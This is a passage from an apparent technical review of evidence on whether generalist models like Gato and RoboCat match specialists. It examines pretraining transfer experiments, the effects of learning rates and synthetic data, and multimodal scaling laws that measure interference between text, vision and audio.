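The Multi-Game Decision Transformer shows that a sequence model can avoid part of this limit. Its data contain everything from beginners' attempts to expert play, recorded while single-game agents were learning. Before each action, the model predicts a probability for every possible return R, the total reward still to come. The program then shifts these probabilities towards high returns:

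$$\log P(R \mid \text{expert}) = \log P_\theta(R) + \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}} + \text{constant}$$

Lee, Nachum and colleagues use κ = 10 and returns from −20 to 100, so a return that is 12 points higher gets about 2.7 times as much extra weight. The first term keeps the program from picking returns to which the model gives almost no probability. The program draws a return from the adjusted distribution, and the model then predicts the action that goes with it. In the original Decision Transformer, the user had to choose the return.

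The Decision Transformer's interquartile mean score was 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for its training data. It also beat a cloning model of the same size on 31 of 41 games. Using smaller, 40-million-parameter versions, Lee, Nachum and colleagues compared training on all the data with training on only the best 10% of episodes. Filtering improved the cloning model, but the Decision Transformer did better with all the data and also outperformed the filtered cloning model.

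These results show that a generalist can improve on the average quality of its data, but they don't show that it matches specialists that learn by trial and error. They also suggest that some of Gato's shortfall comes from behaviour cloning rather than from combining many domains in one network. DeepMind similarly names offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the rewards in recorded data, as another way to close the gap with its Atari experts.

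### Unequal information, data and model versions

Parity also depends on the inputs each model receives. In Meta-World, Gato receives the physics simulator's internal state, while DeepMind gave its small Meta-World-only model just the standard observations, which makes the specialist's high success rate more impressive. In BabyAI, the expert has the advantage because it receives the whole state of the world. Even a perfect learner might not reach 100%, so a shortfall doesn't always mean that the generalist learned badly.

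On BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI level, Gato scored 75%, while two published models trained only on that level scored 77% and 90%, so the gap depends heavily on which specialist is used for comparison. Each specialist had a million demonstrations of the level, while DeepMind collected 100,000 for Gato. Gato also trained on 45 other BabyAI levels, which may have partly made up for the smaller number of demonstrations. The scores are consistent with Gato learning efficiently by drawing on related levels, but also with Gato still losing to the specialists if it had equal data.

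The two robot results come from different versions of Gato, so they do not show that one set of weights can achieve both. DeepMind used the final model to stack unfamiliar shapes. For a separate test on shapes in the training data, it used an earlier architecture and a different selection of data. That version matched or beat the single-task policy on all but one set of shapes.

Few of these comparisons measure how much results vary between training runs. DeepMind evaluated a single Gato because running every test on several models was too expensive, although it saw no statistically significant differences between models on parts of the benchmarks. Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained their 200-million-parameter model once and the 40-million-parameter version five times. The smaller model's interquartile mean averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The larger model's 126% is far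 outside that range, so its advantage over the smaller one is probably real. But if the larger model's results vary as much, one run can't show whether it matches a specialist that is only a few points ahead.

### When a generalist beats a specialist

Some researchers also use specialists' scores to look for transfer. In *On Path to Multimodal Generalist*, Fei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose General-Level, a framework that ranks multimodal models on five levels. Its main criterion is synergy, meaning that what a model learns from some tasks or modalities improves its performance on others. They evaluated over 100 models on the accompanying benchmark, General-Bench, which has more than 700 tasks.

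The scoring doesn't measure this improvement directly. Fei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM*, count a generalist outperforming the best specialist on a task as evidence of synergy. They justify this assumption by saying that it avoids complex, computationally intensive measurements between pairs of tasks. With 700 tasks, there would be almost 245,000 pairs.

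This saves a great deal of work, but the inference is unsafe. Let G be the generalist's score on a task, B the score of the best published specialist, and O the score of a model with the generalist's own architecture, trained only on that task with the same target data. Then

$$G - B = (G - O) + (O - B)$$

A generalist's lead over a published specialist is the sum of two differences. The first, between the generalist and the same architecture trained on this task alone, measures transfer from the other tasks. The second, between that single-task model and the specialist, reflects everything else that separates the two systems, including model size, computing power, design and the amount of data for the task itself. Suppose a large generalist scores 85, a small published specialist scores 80, and the generalist's architecture would score 88 if trained on this task alone. The generalist beats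 the specialist by 5 points and gets credit for synergy, although training on the other tasks lowered its score by 3 points.

The rule can also miss real transfer. Suppose the generalist scores 85, the best specialist scores 95, and the generalist's architecture scores only 70 when trained on that task alone. Training on the other tasks would have added 15 points, but the generalist would get no credit because it scored below the specialist. A model can also lose credit when someone publishes a better specialist, although the model itself hasn't changed.

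The evaluators could hardly retrain more than 100 existing models, so a rough rule may have been the only practical way to rank them. Beating the best specialist on a task is also valuable in itself, and strong evidence of parity on that task. Developers who want to claim synergy could test for it by training single-task versions of their own model on a few dozen randomly chosen tasks, without measuring every pair.

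### What a parity claim needs

A claim that one model matches specialists should list a fixed set of tasks and name the specialist for each. Each specialist should be the best one available under the same rules, not just the agent that supplied the training data. Broad ability on one set of tasks is weak evidence of ability on another. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which it describes as the strongest general-purpose model, struggled with cooperative multi-agent games, questions about 3D space and conversational function calling. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so these weaknesses may be out of date, but developers still have to test each new ability they want to claim.

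Researchers should also decide in advance how large a shortfall they will accept. A small test can miss even a large difference, so failing to find one doesn't establish parity. On the fifth set of shapes in the stacking test, Gato succeeded in 66.5% of 200 trials and the single-task policy in 66%. If both had 200 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse to 10 points better. This rules out a shortfall of 15 points, but not one of 5. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 700 trials of each policy. Researchers also need several training runs, because more trials of one trained network only measure that network's performance.

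Developers should report raw scores, normalised scores and, where possible, success rates for every task. They should also report on how many tasks the model trails the specialist by more than the accepted margin, so that an average does not hide the failures. All these scores have to come from the same set of weights. If the developers fine-tuned the model for particular tasks, they should report those results separately.

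The models' sizes, training data, compute and observations belong in the report too, because they determine what parity would mean in practice. *OFASys* (2022), for example, compares a generalist with 270 million parameters to 15 specialists from the same model family with 186 million each. The generalist is larger than any one specialist, but the 15 specialists together have 2.79 billion parameters, about ten times as many. If the generalist came within a few points of them on every task, using it instead would save a lot of memory, even without positive transfer between tasks.

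## Pretraining experiments: does data from other domains help on a new task?

A generalist may score differently from a specialist because of its other training data, or because of its size, design or compute. Pretraining experiments separate these causes better because researchers keep the network and the new task's data the same, change only what the network learned beforehand, and compare the results after fine-tuning.

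### Gato's four held-out tasks

DeepMind kept all data for four tasks out of Gato's training set, one from each of four domains. In cartpole, a cart must move back and forth to swing the pole hanging from it upright. In assembly, a Meta-World task, a simulated arm must fit a nut onto a peg. In the DM Lab task, the agent must collect green apples before gold ones. The fourth task is the Atari game Boxing.

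To save compute, DeepMind used the version of Gato with 364 million parameters. DeepMind compared models pretrained on all the data, only on data from the new task's domain, only on text and images, and not at all. It fine-tuned each model on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of a single task, and repeated this with three random selections of demonstrations.

| Task | Does all data beat same-domain data? | Do text and images alone beat no pretraining? |
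|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (sensor readings) | Yes | No difference |
| Assembly (sensor readings) | Yes, by a smaller but consistent margin | No, they do harm |
| Collecting apples (images) | No visible difference | Yes |
| Boxing (images) | No benefit from either | No; training from scratch did best |

Cartpole and assembly are the best evidence for cross-domain transfer in Gato, because on these tasks the model pretrained on all data beat the one pretrained only on same-domain data. Text and images did not help on their own, which suggests that the useful data came from other control tasks. Some of those tasks may have been very similar to the test tasks. For example, DeepMind lists the DM Control Suite's bodies with randomly altered joints and limbs as separate datasets. If the same-domain model did not train on these, they may explain part of the gain on cartpole.

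On the apple task, pretraining on DM Lab alone already brought the model close to the maximum reward of 19, so adding other domains could hardly show a benefit. Pretraining on text and images did help compared with no pretraining. DeepMind suggests that this is because DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural, so what a network learns from captioned photographs may carry over.

Even pretraining on dozens of other Atari games did not help in Boxing. DeepMind suggests the game looks too different from the rest of the data. It also cites earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because their visuals, controls and strategies differ so much.

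Two details of the fine-tuning make small differences hard to interpret. DeepMind tested each model every 100 steps, averaged every five consecutive results, and reported the highest average. Because there are nearly a hundred averages, a model whose scores fluctuate a lot gets a higher result than a steadier model of the same average quality. DeepMind also reports a single learning rate (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights) for all the fine-tuned models, a twentieth of the highest rate used to pretrain the 364-million-parameter model. Such a low rate suits a pretrained network but may have held back the model that started from random weights. If so, that model's win in Boxing is more surprising.

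### Stacking blue on green

Gato's largest gain on a new task came on a real robot. In all its pretraining data for stacking, the arm put a red object on a blue one. DeepMind then gave it a new task, stacking blue on green, with shapes that were also missing from the pretraining data. A person steering the arm with a 3D mouse recorded 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes, and DeepMind fine-tuned the full-size Gato on them. Adding some simulated demonstrations of the same task improved the result.

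Gato then succeeded in 60% of its attempts. A behaviour-cloning model trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. It usually moved towards the blue object and occasionally placed it on the green one, but the stack was almost never stable.

The gap is too large to be chance, but the experiment doesn't show which pretraining data helped. Gato had already trained on about 387,000 simulated and 15,000 real episodes of the same type of arm stacking blocks. It mainly had to learn which colours to look for, while the model trained from scratch had to learn to grip, lift and balance objects from the new demonstrations alone. A model pretrained only on stacking might have done just as well, but DeepMind did not test one on this task. The model trained from scratch may also have lacked the simulated demonstrations.

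In simulation, DeepMind did test a 364-million-parameter model pretrained only on stacking data, using the original red-on-blue task with new shapes. This model did best overall. After fine-tuning on a single episode, it matched an agent that had trained on 35,000 episodes with the new shapes, and with more episodes it did better. A model pretrained only on the DM Control Suite also beat the all-data model, both before fine-tuning and after many episodes of it. DeepMind concludes that Gato may not use what it learned from text when it adapts to robotics. Gato's 60% on the real robot is therefore probably due more to its earlier training on stacking than to Atari, captions or conversation.

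### Adapting to unseen games and robot tasks

Lee, Nachum and colleagues tested transfer within Atari. They left Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner out of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's training data. After pretraining the model on the other 41 games, they fine-tuned a separate copy for each new game on 1% of its recorded play, without selecting the better episodes. The Decision Transformer did better on all five games than four other methods pretrained on the same 41 games, and larger versions of it adapted better than smaller ones.

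Only one model in the main comparison had no pretraining. It was a version of CQL, the conventional reinforcement-learning method that Chen and colleagues compared with the original Decision Transformer. All the pretrained models beat it, including a pretrained version of CQL. Comparing the two versions of CQL is a fair test of transfer, and it shows that learning other games helped. But the main comparison doesn't include a Decision Transformer trained from scratch on the same 1% of data, so it doesn't show how much of that model's success came from pretraining.

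Differences in the games and the fine-tuning data may explain why pretraining helped here but didn't help Gato in Boxing. Boxing is a single game, while the five games here include common types such as mazes and shooters, which are probably more similar to tasks in the training set. DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on a strong agent's best episodes, which a network may be able to imitate without much pretraining. The fine-tuning data here was a small sample of play by both beginners and experts, which leaves more for pretraining to contribute.

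*RoboCat* describes a similar test with robots. The developers pretrained a model of Gato's size on 240 robot-arm tasks and fine-tuned it separately on each of 13 new ones. The model put fruit into a bowl in 84% of attempts after either 500 or 1,000 demonstrations. It also learned to lift a gear using an arm and three-fingered hand that were not in its pretraining data, succeeding in 56% of attempts after 500 demonstrations and 86% after 1,000. It rarely fitted wooden shapes into matching holes, succeeding in 6% of attempts after 500 demonstrations and 13% after 1,000.

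The developers compared RoboCat with vision models pretrained on images and captions but not on robot data. They tested 59 of these in simulation and fine-tuned the best two on the new real-world tasks. Both did very poorly, even with 1,000 demonstrations. Pretraining on other robot tasks apparently helped much more than pretraining for general image recognition, although the two vision models were also smaller, with 197 and 438 million parameters against RoboCat's 1.18 billion.

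The developers also trained RoboCat-lim, a model of the same size, only on stacking and other building tasks. They then fine-tuned it on the blue-on-green demonstrations that DeepMind had collected for Gato. It reached 82% success with 100 demonstrations and 88% with all 500, compared with Gato's 60%. This fits with the evidence that related data matter most, but the models also differ in other ways. RoboCat-lim receives a picture of the finished task as its goal and has a different image encoder. The developers also point out that Gato's pretraining did not include these shapes, while its fine-tuning included extra simulated episodes.

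Adding more robot tasks helped. The full RoboCat outperformed RoboCat-lim on the tasks RoboCat-lim trained on, and it adapted better to putting fruit into a bowl and taking it out. The full model's extra data included lifting fruit and vegetables, so at least some of this transfer was between closely related skills.

### Can a language model's weights help with other data?

Text and photographs contributed little to most of these results. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, had reported much stronger transfer from language. They froze the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, so that further training could not change them. For each new task they trained only an input layer, an output layer, the position vectors and some scaling factors. On one image task, these trained parts made up about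 0.09% of the network.

The seven non-language tasks included recalling strings of bits, working out nested list operations (ListOps), recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) and objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10), and classifying proteins by how they fold. The frozen language model did about as well as transformers trained in full on each task. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence that language models learn computations that work on any kind of sequence.

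They also froze networks with other starting weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tasks.

| Weights of the frozen layers | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on language | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 12.7 |
| Trained on images | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 7.5 |
| Trained to recall bits | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 7.8 |
| Random, with the language model's statistics | 37.4 | 97.2 | 56.5 | 11.0 |
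| Random | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 9.3 |

For the fourth row, Lu and colleagues drew the weights at random, keeping only the average and spread of the language model's weights in each layer. This removes everything the model learned about language but preserves about three quarters of the gain on ListOps, most of the gain on MNIST and half the gain on proteins. On CIFAR-10, it does worse than ordinary random weights. Some, but not all, of the apparent transfer therefore came from a better scale for the starting weights.

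A few months later, *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that the comparison with full training depended on the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used the same rate for all but one task. That rate was just below the point where training the whole network becomes unstable, which made full training look worse than it was. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates, running each setting three times and choosing the best rate on separate validation data. They also fixed an error in the ListOps data that had cut off long sequences and dropped the closing brackets.

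| Model | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Language-pretrained, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, fully trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Language-pretrained, fully trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

With suitable learning rates, full training beat freezing on every task. For networks with the same starting weights, it scored between 10 and 19 points higher on every task except MNIST, where the gap was less than one point. The benefit of language pretraining shrank. Among fully trained networks, it still added almost six points on the task that presents photographs one pixel at a time and 0.3 points on MNIST, but it made no clear difference on the other two tasks.

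The same problem could affect any comparison that uses one learning rate for pretrained and untrained networks, including DeepMind's held-out tests. Researchers can avoid it by tuning the rate separately for each type of network.

### Wikipedia, random numbers and simulated bodies

In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) tested whether language pretraining also helps with control tasks that involve no language. They trained a network the same size as the original Decision Transformer on Wikipedia articles for six hours. They then fine-tuned both this network and GPT-2 on the nine datasets of simulated running and hopping bodies that Chen and colleagues had used.

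On a scale where an expert scores 100, the model pretrained on Wikipedia averaged 78.3 and GPT-2 averaged 80.1, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer without pretraining. Language pretraining also sped up learning. When trained on expert and mediocre recordings of a walking body, the Wikipedia model came within two points of its best score in 43 minutes, while the Decision Transformer took 3 hours and 14 minutes. When Reid and colleagues froze the main layers, scores fell by up to 39%, which agrees with Rothermel and colleagues' findings.

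The gain of 3.6 points is less certain than it looks because Reid and colleagues copied the Decision Transformer's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning it, and ran their own models only three times. They also added two training losses, one that pulled the control inputs towards word vectors and one that continued the language training, but removing either one made little difference in their tests. The training times come from two different implementations, so some of the speed-up may be due to the code. On four Atari games, the pretrained models scored slightly higher on average, but the results varied too much between runs to establish an advantage.

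Pretraining on images had the opposite effect. Image GPT, a model with GPT-2's architecture that predicts pictures pixel by pixel, averaged only 3.7 after fine-tuning. Reid and colleagues suggest this is because language and movement are naturally sequential, while pictures have to be converted into a sequence.

*On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (Takagi, 2022) found that the image model's poor results may come partly from very large gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. Training programs commonly clip gradients, scaling them down when they exceed a limit, and this can distort learning. If that happened here, the score of 3.7 reflects how the researchers fine-tuned the model more than whether knowledge of images is useful for control.

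Takagi also fine-tuned the language model without any earlier timesteps in its context, and the model still learned efficiently. Its advantage therefore can't come entirely from being better at using earlier parts of a sequence. Takagi's follow-up analysis supports the idea that language pretraining stores something like context in the weights, which the model uses for control.

A more direct way to find out whether language matters is to replace it with data that have no meaning. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such a test. The researchers generated sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. They used 100 states. For each state i, they drew 100 random numbers u and turned them into probabilities for the next state j:

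$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} e^{u_{ik}}}$$

If the random numbers lie between 0 and 1, the most likely next state is at most 2.7 times as probable as the least likely one, so the sequences are close to pure noise. The network learned to predict the next state, as a language model predicts the next word piece. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 12 datasets of simulated bodies, with 20 runs for each.

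Without pretraining, the Decision Transformer averaged 67.7. Pretraining on Wikipedia raised this to 69.9, and pretraining on the random sequences raised it to 73.6 with a quarter as many updates. The reported variation between runs implies a standard error of about 0.6 points for each difference, so either gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But almost half of the gain from random sequences came from two of the three datasets for the hopping body.

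Making the sequences more like language did not help. When each state depended on the previous five states instead of one, the average fell to 71.8. With a vocabulary of 100,000 states, the average was 72.4. Even pretraining on independent random tokens, which contain nothing to predict, did at least as well as pretraining on Wikipedia. Pretraining on simple synthetic data also improved CQL, which used an ordinary feedforward network instead of a transformer.

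The improvement therefore doesn't require the meaning or grammar of Wikipedia text. The network may benefit simply because pretraining moves its weights into a range from which it learns more easily. Language may still contribute something, because two kinds of pretraining can lead to similar scores for different reasons. The networks were also tiny, and the bodies had no instructions to follow. A robot told to "put the apple next to the mug" needs to know what the words mean, which random sequences can't teach it.

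Pretraining on text and images improved Gato's results on the apple task but not on cartpole. If the advantage over training from scratch came from having trained on anything at all, as this finding suggests it could, it should have appeared in both tasks. The difference makes DeepMind's explanation, that the network learned useful visual features, more plausible. A model pretrained on random sequences would have tested that explanation directly.

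### The nearest specialist as a baseline

Critics of Gato have argued that DeepMind compared it with the wrong alternative and that Gato is an unnecessary step in learning a new task. Most of its control data came from existing specialists. The critics say a developer could fine-tune the specialist closest to the new task and use the compute that Gato's pretraining would have taken for further training. Specialists are also usually much smaller, so each training step takes less compute.

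Fine-tuning in the held-out tests took 10,000 steps of 64 sequences, or about 655 million tokens. Gato's pretraining took about 524 billion, 800 times as many. Skipping pretraining would therefore save a lot of compute on a single task, and a developer who has to pay for pretraining would need many new tasks to justify it.

DeepMind's held-out tests do not include a model that started from the single most similar policy. The closest comparison is the same-domain model, which learned many tasks from one domain. Pretraining on all the data beat it on cartpole and, by a smaller margin, on assembly, but lost to it in simulated stacking. The critics conclude that the best training set probably lies somewhere between one related task and all available data.

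One reply is that developers often can't use the nearest specialist. The demonstrations may come from people, as they did for blue-on-green stacking, in which case there is no network to fine-tune. The specialist may depend on the internal state of a simulator, which a real robot can't observe. Or its owner may have released recordings of its behaviour but not the network. A generalist can learn from the recordings in all these cases, although so could a smaller model trained only on related recordings.

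Defenders of the generalist approach also expect transfer to grow with scale, because Gato was small and a larger network trained on more tasks might learn more of what those tasks share. Some results fit this expectation. In simulated stacking, larger versions of Gato generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt, and larger versions of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer adapted better to new games. Reid and colleagues found that language-pretrained models tended to improve with size, from about 600,000 to 84 million parameters, while models trained from scratch tended to get worse.

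But a larger model may adapt better because it gets more out of related data. Of these three results, only Reid and colleagues' isolates the effect of pretraining on a distant domain, and the experiments with random sequences make it doubtful that the language itself was responsible for the benefit. The critics could also use a larger budget to train a larger model only on related tasks. The two sides disagree about whether the advantage of pretraining on all the data, rather than only on same-domain data, grows with model size, and DeepMind measured that advantage on the four held-out tasks at only one size.

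## Joint training experiments with text, images and speech

In pretraining experiments, models train on one kind of data after another, but Gato trained on all its domains at once, so they competed for the same weights throughout training. Researchers have studied joint training most closely with text, images and speech, because there is enough of this data to train hundreds of models on different mixtures and fit a formula to the results.

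### The law for one modality

Most of these studies start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for models trained on text:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers train models of several sizes on several amounts of data, then choose the five constants E, A, B, α and β that best reproduce the measured losses.

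E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and it is above zero because no model can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. The N term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the D term is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. Khandelwal and colleagues found that both exponents were 0.34 on text, so doubling the parameters cuts the N term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the D term by the same percentage.

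The exponents also determine how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so model size and data should grow at the same rate when the exponents are equal. For audio, Khandelwal and colleagues found α = 0.32 and β = 0.52. The data term shrinks faster than the size term, so more of the budget should go into parameters. With ten times as much compute, the best audio model has about 4.2 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.4 times as many tokens.

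This formula has no term for other modalities. Researchers who want to measure whether training on one modality helps or harms performance in another have to add one, and the form they choose partly determines which effects they can find.

### Synergy and the competition barrier

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They used seven kinds of data: text, images, captioned images, speech, speech with transcripts, computer code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They count all seven as modalities because a model trained on one predicts the others much less well, although code and molecules written this way would usually count as text.

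They turned everything into discrete tokens, with 1,024 tokens for an image and 50 for a second of speech. After fitting the single-modality law to each kind of data, they trained models on seven pairs, taking half the tokens from each side. They then fitted this formula to modalities i and j:

$$L(N, D_i, D_j) = \frac{L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(|D_i| + |D_j|)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

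The fraction at the start is the average loss of two specialists of size N, one for each modality. If the modalities had nothing in common and did not compete, the joint model would match this average. C is the most that information shared by the two modalities could reduce the joint model's loss. The last two terms are the increase in loss from learning both modalities in one network with limited parameters and limited training.

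Aghajanyan and colleagues speak of synergy when the gain exceeds the cost:

$$C_{ij} > \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(|D_i| + |D_j|)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

A pair of modalities is at the competition barrier when the two sides are equal. On one side of this barrier, two separate models would do better than one joint model.

This comparison holds model size and the amount of target data equal and averages the results over the two modalities. A pair would count as synergistic if joint training lowered the loss on speech by 0.10 but raised the loss on text by 0.04, because the average loss would still fall.

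In the formula, C stays the same at every scale, while the penalty terms shrink as models and datasets grow. The formula therefore assumes that any pair with a positive C will eventually cross the barrier. The experiments can estimate the scale at which this happens.

For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. This was an extrapolation, since the largest model used to fit the formula had 6.7 billion parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested the prediction with a 30-billion-parameter model and about 50 billion tokens, and the joint model did cross the barrier. The speech recordings had no transcripts, so the gain did not depend on matching speech with text.

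This is the best evidence that scale can turn competition into synergy, but it comes from one pair of modalities and one joint run at that size. The size of the gain is also unclear, because the chart's caption defines a ratio that rises when the joint model does better, but then describes a ratio below 1 as success.

The average loss can also hide a stall in one modality during training. In one training run of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the loss on speech stopped falling for about 15,000 steps while the average kept falling smoothly. Such stalls were rarer in larger models.

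### Sharing parameters from the first layer

A joint model can share nearly all its parameters across modalities or give each modality some of its own. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 image-text models entirely from scratch to compare such designs. In early fusion, one simple layer turns image patches into vectors, and a single transformer processes images and text together from its first layer, much as in Gato. In late fusion, images first go through a separate encoder. All the models read both images and text but generated only text.

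At equal compute, the two designs reached about the same loss, with a slight advantage for early fusion at small budgets. The best early-fusion models were also smaller, so they need less compute to run. Sharing weights from the start therefore did no visible harm, at least as measured by loss averaged over captions, web pages with pictures, and plain text.

The comparison changes the architecture but not the training data, so it does not measure transfer. Shukor and colleagues also fitted no term for interference. Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring transfer. They compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model pretrained on more than two trillion text tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens. They estimate that catching up on plain text and on web pages with pictures may take as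 many as a trillion. The text pretraining therefore replaced only a modest amount of captioned data.

Another approach is to make the mixture itself an input to the law. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, write h_i for the share of domain i in the training tokens and add a term that depends on these shares:

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

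In this version, the best mixture is the same at every scale. A second version lets it change with model size and the amount of training data. The researchers fitted both versions to image-text models with fewer than a billion parameters, then used them to predict the losses of models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on new mixtures.

Such a law helps a developer choose a mixture, but it does not distinguish interference from displacement. If the total number of tokens is fixed, adding captions reduces the amount of text, and the loss on text may rise just because the model was trained on less of it.

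### Effective parameters and effective data

Khandelwal and colleagues separate these effects by giving each direction of influence its own coefficient. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of text, vision and audio. In every layer, a router picked two of 16 experts for each token, and one additional expert processed every token. The runs covered each modality alone, each pair, and mixtures of all three. The models learned to predict image and audio tokens as well as text.

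The modalities partly overlapped. The vision data were images with captions, half with the image first and half with the caption first, and half of the audio data also contained text. The vision and audio losses therefore include the loss on some text tokens.

The law keeps the shape of the single-modality formula. For a target modality m, it replaces N with an effective number of parameters and D with an effective number of tokens:

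$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = N\, e^{c_m (1 - h_m)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{eff}} = D_u\, \phi_m(r)\, \exp\Big(\sum_{k \neq m} v_{k \to m}\, h_k\Big)$$

Here h_m is the target's share of all training tokens, and 1 − h_m is the share of the other modalities. The capacity-sharing coefficient c_m is negative if the other modalities leave the target with fewer useful parameters. The table shows the result for a target that makes up 10% of the mixture.

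| Target | Capacity coefficient | Share of parameters the target keeps | Increase in its size term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.46 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Vision | −0.85 | 0.47 | about 50% |
| Audio | −1.87 | 0.19 | 73% |

For audio, the calculation is e^(−1.87 × 0.9), or about 0.19. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, audio therefore has the same size term as in an audio-only model with about 1.5 billion. The effect on the loss is less drastic, because the size term is only one part of the loss and grows much more slowly than the parameter count shrinks.

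In the formula for effective data, D_u is the number of different target tokens and φ(r) is the value of r passes through them. For vision, φ levels off at 2, so repetition can add at most the equivalent of one pass through fresh images. For audio, it levels off at 2.76. By this formula, 40 passes through the same image data would be worth two passes through fresh data, somewhat less than the rough estimate of 2.7 for Gato's Atari data.

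The transfer coefficient v from k to m shows how modality k changes the value of the target modality m's own tokens. It is positive if k helps and negative if k harms. Khandelwal and colleagues also refitted the law several times, each time leaving out either one of the four middle model sizes or a random tenth of the data points. The last two columns give the average and standard deviation of these refits.

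| Direction | All runs | One model size left out | Random tenth left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision to text | −0.558 | −0.635 ± 0.245 | −0.595 ± 0.104 |
| Text to vision | −0.583 | −0.651 ± 0.088 | −0.605 ± 0.088 |
| Vision to audio | −0.795 | −0.798 ± 0.093 | −0.825 ± 0.174 |
| Text to audio | −0.102 | −0.411 ± 0.327 | −0.240 ± 0.118 |
| Audio to text | +0.146 | +0.009 ± 0.366 | +0.043 ± 0.292 |
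| Audio to vision | +0.130 | +0.104 ± 0.231 | −0.014 ± 0.206 |

Suppose a developer adds 100 billion vision tokens to a trillion text tokens. Vision makes up 9.1% of the mixture, and the text tokens keep e^(−0.558 × 0.091), or 95%, of their value. The loss is equivalent to removing about 50 billion text tokens, or half a text token for each vision token. It comes from interference rather than displacement, because the model still trains on the full trillion text tokens.

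Vision does the most harm to audio. In a mixture of 80% text, 10% vision and 10% audio, the audio tokens keep about 85% of their value. Vision tokens cause half of the loss, although there are eight times as many text tokens. Audio's effect on text and vision is too unstable to distinguish from zero. Text harms vision mainly in image generation, and appears to help with reading images.

### How firmly the runs support the coefficients

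The refits suggest that vision harms both text and audio, and that text harms vision. Another check makes the transfer coefficients look less reliable. When Khandelwal and colleagues removed all six transfer coefficients from the law, its average error hardly changed, and its worst error on the training runs rose only from 2.16% to 2.61%. Removing the capacity coefficients raised the average error by 38%.

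Lost capacity and devalued data are hard to separate partly because both kinds of coefficient depend on the same shares. In a mixture of two modalities, all the data outside the target modality comes from the other one, so the fit can distinguish the two causes only by how the harm changes with model size and with the number of tokens. The estimate of total harm may be fairly reliable even if the split between the causes is not.

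The capacity coefficients also change with the model sizes used to fit them. The coefficient for audio was −0.81 when fitted to the two smallest sizes and −2.11 when fitted to the four smallest. At 10% of the mixture, audio would keep 48% of the parameters by one estimate and 15% by the other, so 0.19 is a rough figure.

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested the law on three runs they had not used to fit it. In one, they trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters from scratch on 200 billion tokens. In the other two, they continued training a text-only model with 8.3 billion parameters on mixed data, which none of the original runs had done. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones, and five were within 1.1% (the paper counts six). The exception was the text loss in a run whose new data were only 20% text. It jumped when the new data were introduced and had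 not recovered by the end, so it finished well above the prediction.

These percentages make the predictions look more precise than they are, because much of the loss is the constant E. In the 12.6-billion-parameter run, the text loss was 2.43, of which 1.91 is E. Only the remaining 0.52 depends on the model and the data, and the prediction error of 0.06 is about 12% of that. Because this run was 92.5% text, it hardly tested whether other modalities harm text. It was a much harder test for audio, which made up less than 4% of the mixture, and the audio prediction was off by 2.1%.

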